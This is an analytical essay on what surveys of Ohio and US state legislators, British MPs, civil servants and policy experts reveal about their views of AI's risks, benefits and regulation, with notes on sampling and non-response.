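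Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll that 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered. Most respondents used AI in their work. Only one (3%) thought people should avoid AI, and 10% mainly associated it with job losses, but 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more.

Ohio legislators in a survey reported by Axios differed sharply by party over who should regulate AI. The federal government was the choice of 73% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, while 7% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose the states. The percentages imply that only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans replied, so the 45-point gap in support for federal regulation has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. Only two Republicans and no Democrats wanted no regulation. None of the questions that Axios reports covered whether AI's risks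 outweigh its benefits.

### Why support for regulation isn't a verdict on AI

Among the state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed, 96% said AI needs careful management, but only about 30% thought the risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits. So at least roughly two-thirds wanted AI managed carefully but did not think the risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits.

Some members of the public also expect AI to be beneficial but want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it. That group included only about 90 people, so the figure could be 10 points too high or too low.

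In the full Annenberg sample, 65% of adults said there was too little regulation of AI, but only 42% expected AI's effect to be negative, so at least 23% must have wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect. The two opinions are still related, since 83% of those who expected a very negative effect said the government had done too little.

Judging people's views of AI by their support for regulation can also hide differences between groups. In Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts were far more positive about AI than the public, yet majorities of both worried that regulation would be too weak. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that technology workers were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it.

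Some policymakers want regulation because they expect AI to be useful. In IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter, a multistate group of policymakers argues that AI could help people live longer, fuller lives. They write that legislators must address the risks and build consumers' trust to realise AI's benefits fully.

Votes on AI laws are hard to interpret, because legislators can support the same bill for opposite reasons. In 2019 both parties in Illinois backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may accept such mild rules as a first step, while Republicans may hope to prevent stricter ones.

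A business may also want regulation to protect itself from competition. In the same year, Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect the software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. One of the bill's strongest supporters was a trade association of bail insurers, who stood to lose business if courts relied on the software instead of bail.

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members could have voted for it because they feared AI or because they wanted Europeans to trust AI enough to use it, so the result is weak evidence of how members weigh AI's risks against its benefits.

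### British MPs, civil servants and policy specialists

Surveys of British members of parliament have asked about optimism and trust. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted for a network of AI policy professionals, 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI. Only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society, so nearly half of the optimists, if not more, did not feel they understood them. About half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to parliament, so the survey is a poor guide to the current parliament.

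Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes YouGov research for Appraise with a representative sample of more than 100 MPs. Their trust in AI varied significantly depending on what it was used for, and 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. An MP could share that discomfort and still think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

The available figure for civil servants measures how often they use AI, not what they think of its risks and benefits. Governing, an American magazine about state and local government, cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 51% of federal, state and local government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Horowitz and Kahn found that local officials who used AI more were more supportive of many of its other uses. But employees may use AI only because their managers expect them to.

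Foreign-policy specialists have mostly been asked about AI's dangers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey of 350 experts, most thought AI governance was failing, which is a judgement about institutions rather than about AI's risks and benefits. Members of the LEAP forecasting panel were asked for an overall verdict, but the result combines think-tank researchers' answers with those of other kinds of expert, so it can't be read as the view of policy specialists.

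### Who replies, and for whom they speak

Officials are hard to survey because they are busy and many organisations want their opinions. Only 1.8% of the state legislators' offices that Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, and none were in California or Texas. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and time in office, but nobody can check whether its members were also typical in their interest in AI.

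If legislators were evenly split on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but 2.2% of those who see greater risks answered the survey and only 1.4% of the others did, 61% of respondents would say the risks are greater.

Small populations do have one statistical advantage. If a pollster draws a random sample of n people from a population of N, the usual margin of error shrinks by a factor of

√((N − n) / (N − 1)).

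The finite population correction reduces the margin of error for a sample of 100 of the UK's 650 MPs from 9.8 percentage points to 9.0. It makes almost no difference for a sample of 129 of 7,355 US state legislators, and it doesn't correct for non-response.

Surveys of officials may also include answers from their staff. Jacobson and colleagues allowed staff to complete their questionnaire, so some of the "legislators" in the results may be aides. An aide might give the member's known position, guess the member's view or give a personal opinion. An aide who handles technology policy may also know more about AI than the member does.

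Officials' public statements may also differ from their private views. A confidential survey gives them less reason to hide their views than a recorded vote or a signed letter does, but they may still answer as officeholders. Horowitz and Kahn asked local officials whether they supported the development of self-driving cars and whether they would ride in one. Support was stronger than willingness to ride for 39% of them and weaker for 10%. The 39% may have overstated their support, or they may have thought their own nervousness was a bad basis for policy.

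### Do policymakers fall between researchers and the public?

In Britain, 14% of the public said in 2023 that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and 54% of AI researchers said so in 2024. In 2023, 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI, but that figure is not directly comparable because the MPs answered a different question. Someone who thinks the risks and benefits are equal could still feel optimistic, so the 44% may overstate how many MPs would have said that the benefits are greater.

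For a fair test, all three groups would need to answer the same net-benefit question in the same months. Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey of the public and technology workers, so suitable wording already exists.

Existing surveys suggest that policymakers have no single position between experts and the public, because their answers depend heavily on how AI is used. Local officials' net support differed by 77 points between disaster planning and prison sentences. Among state legislators, the share of Democrats who saw greater risks was 37 points higher for autonomous weapons than for self-driving cars. The share of Republicans who saw greater risks was 30 points higher for recommendations than for policing or labour.

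Party matters a great deal for legislators' views on some uses of AI but hardly at all for others, and it also seems to have mattered less for their general attitudes. When Jacobson and colleagues analysed 12 of their broader questions, the main division was between enthusiasm for innovation and concern for ethics and regulation. This division accounted for 54% of the variation in answers and was only weakly related to party. But only 91 legislators answered all 12 questions, and they did so before ChatGPT was released. Democrats in the general public have since become more worried about AI than Republicans, and the same may have happened among legislators.
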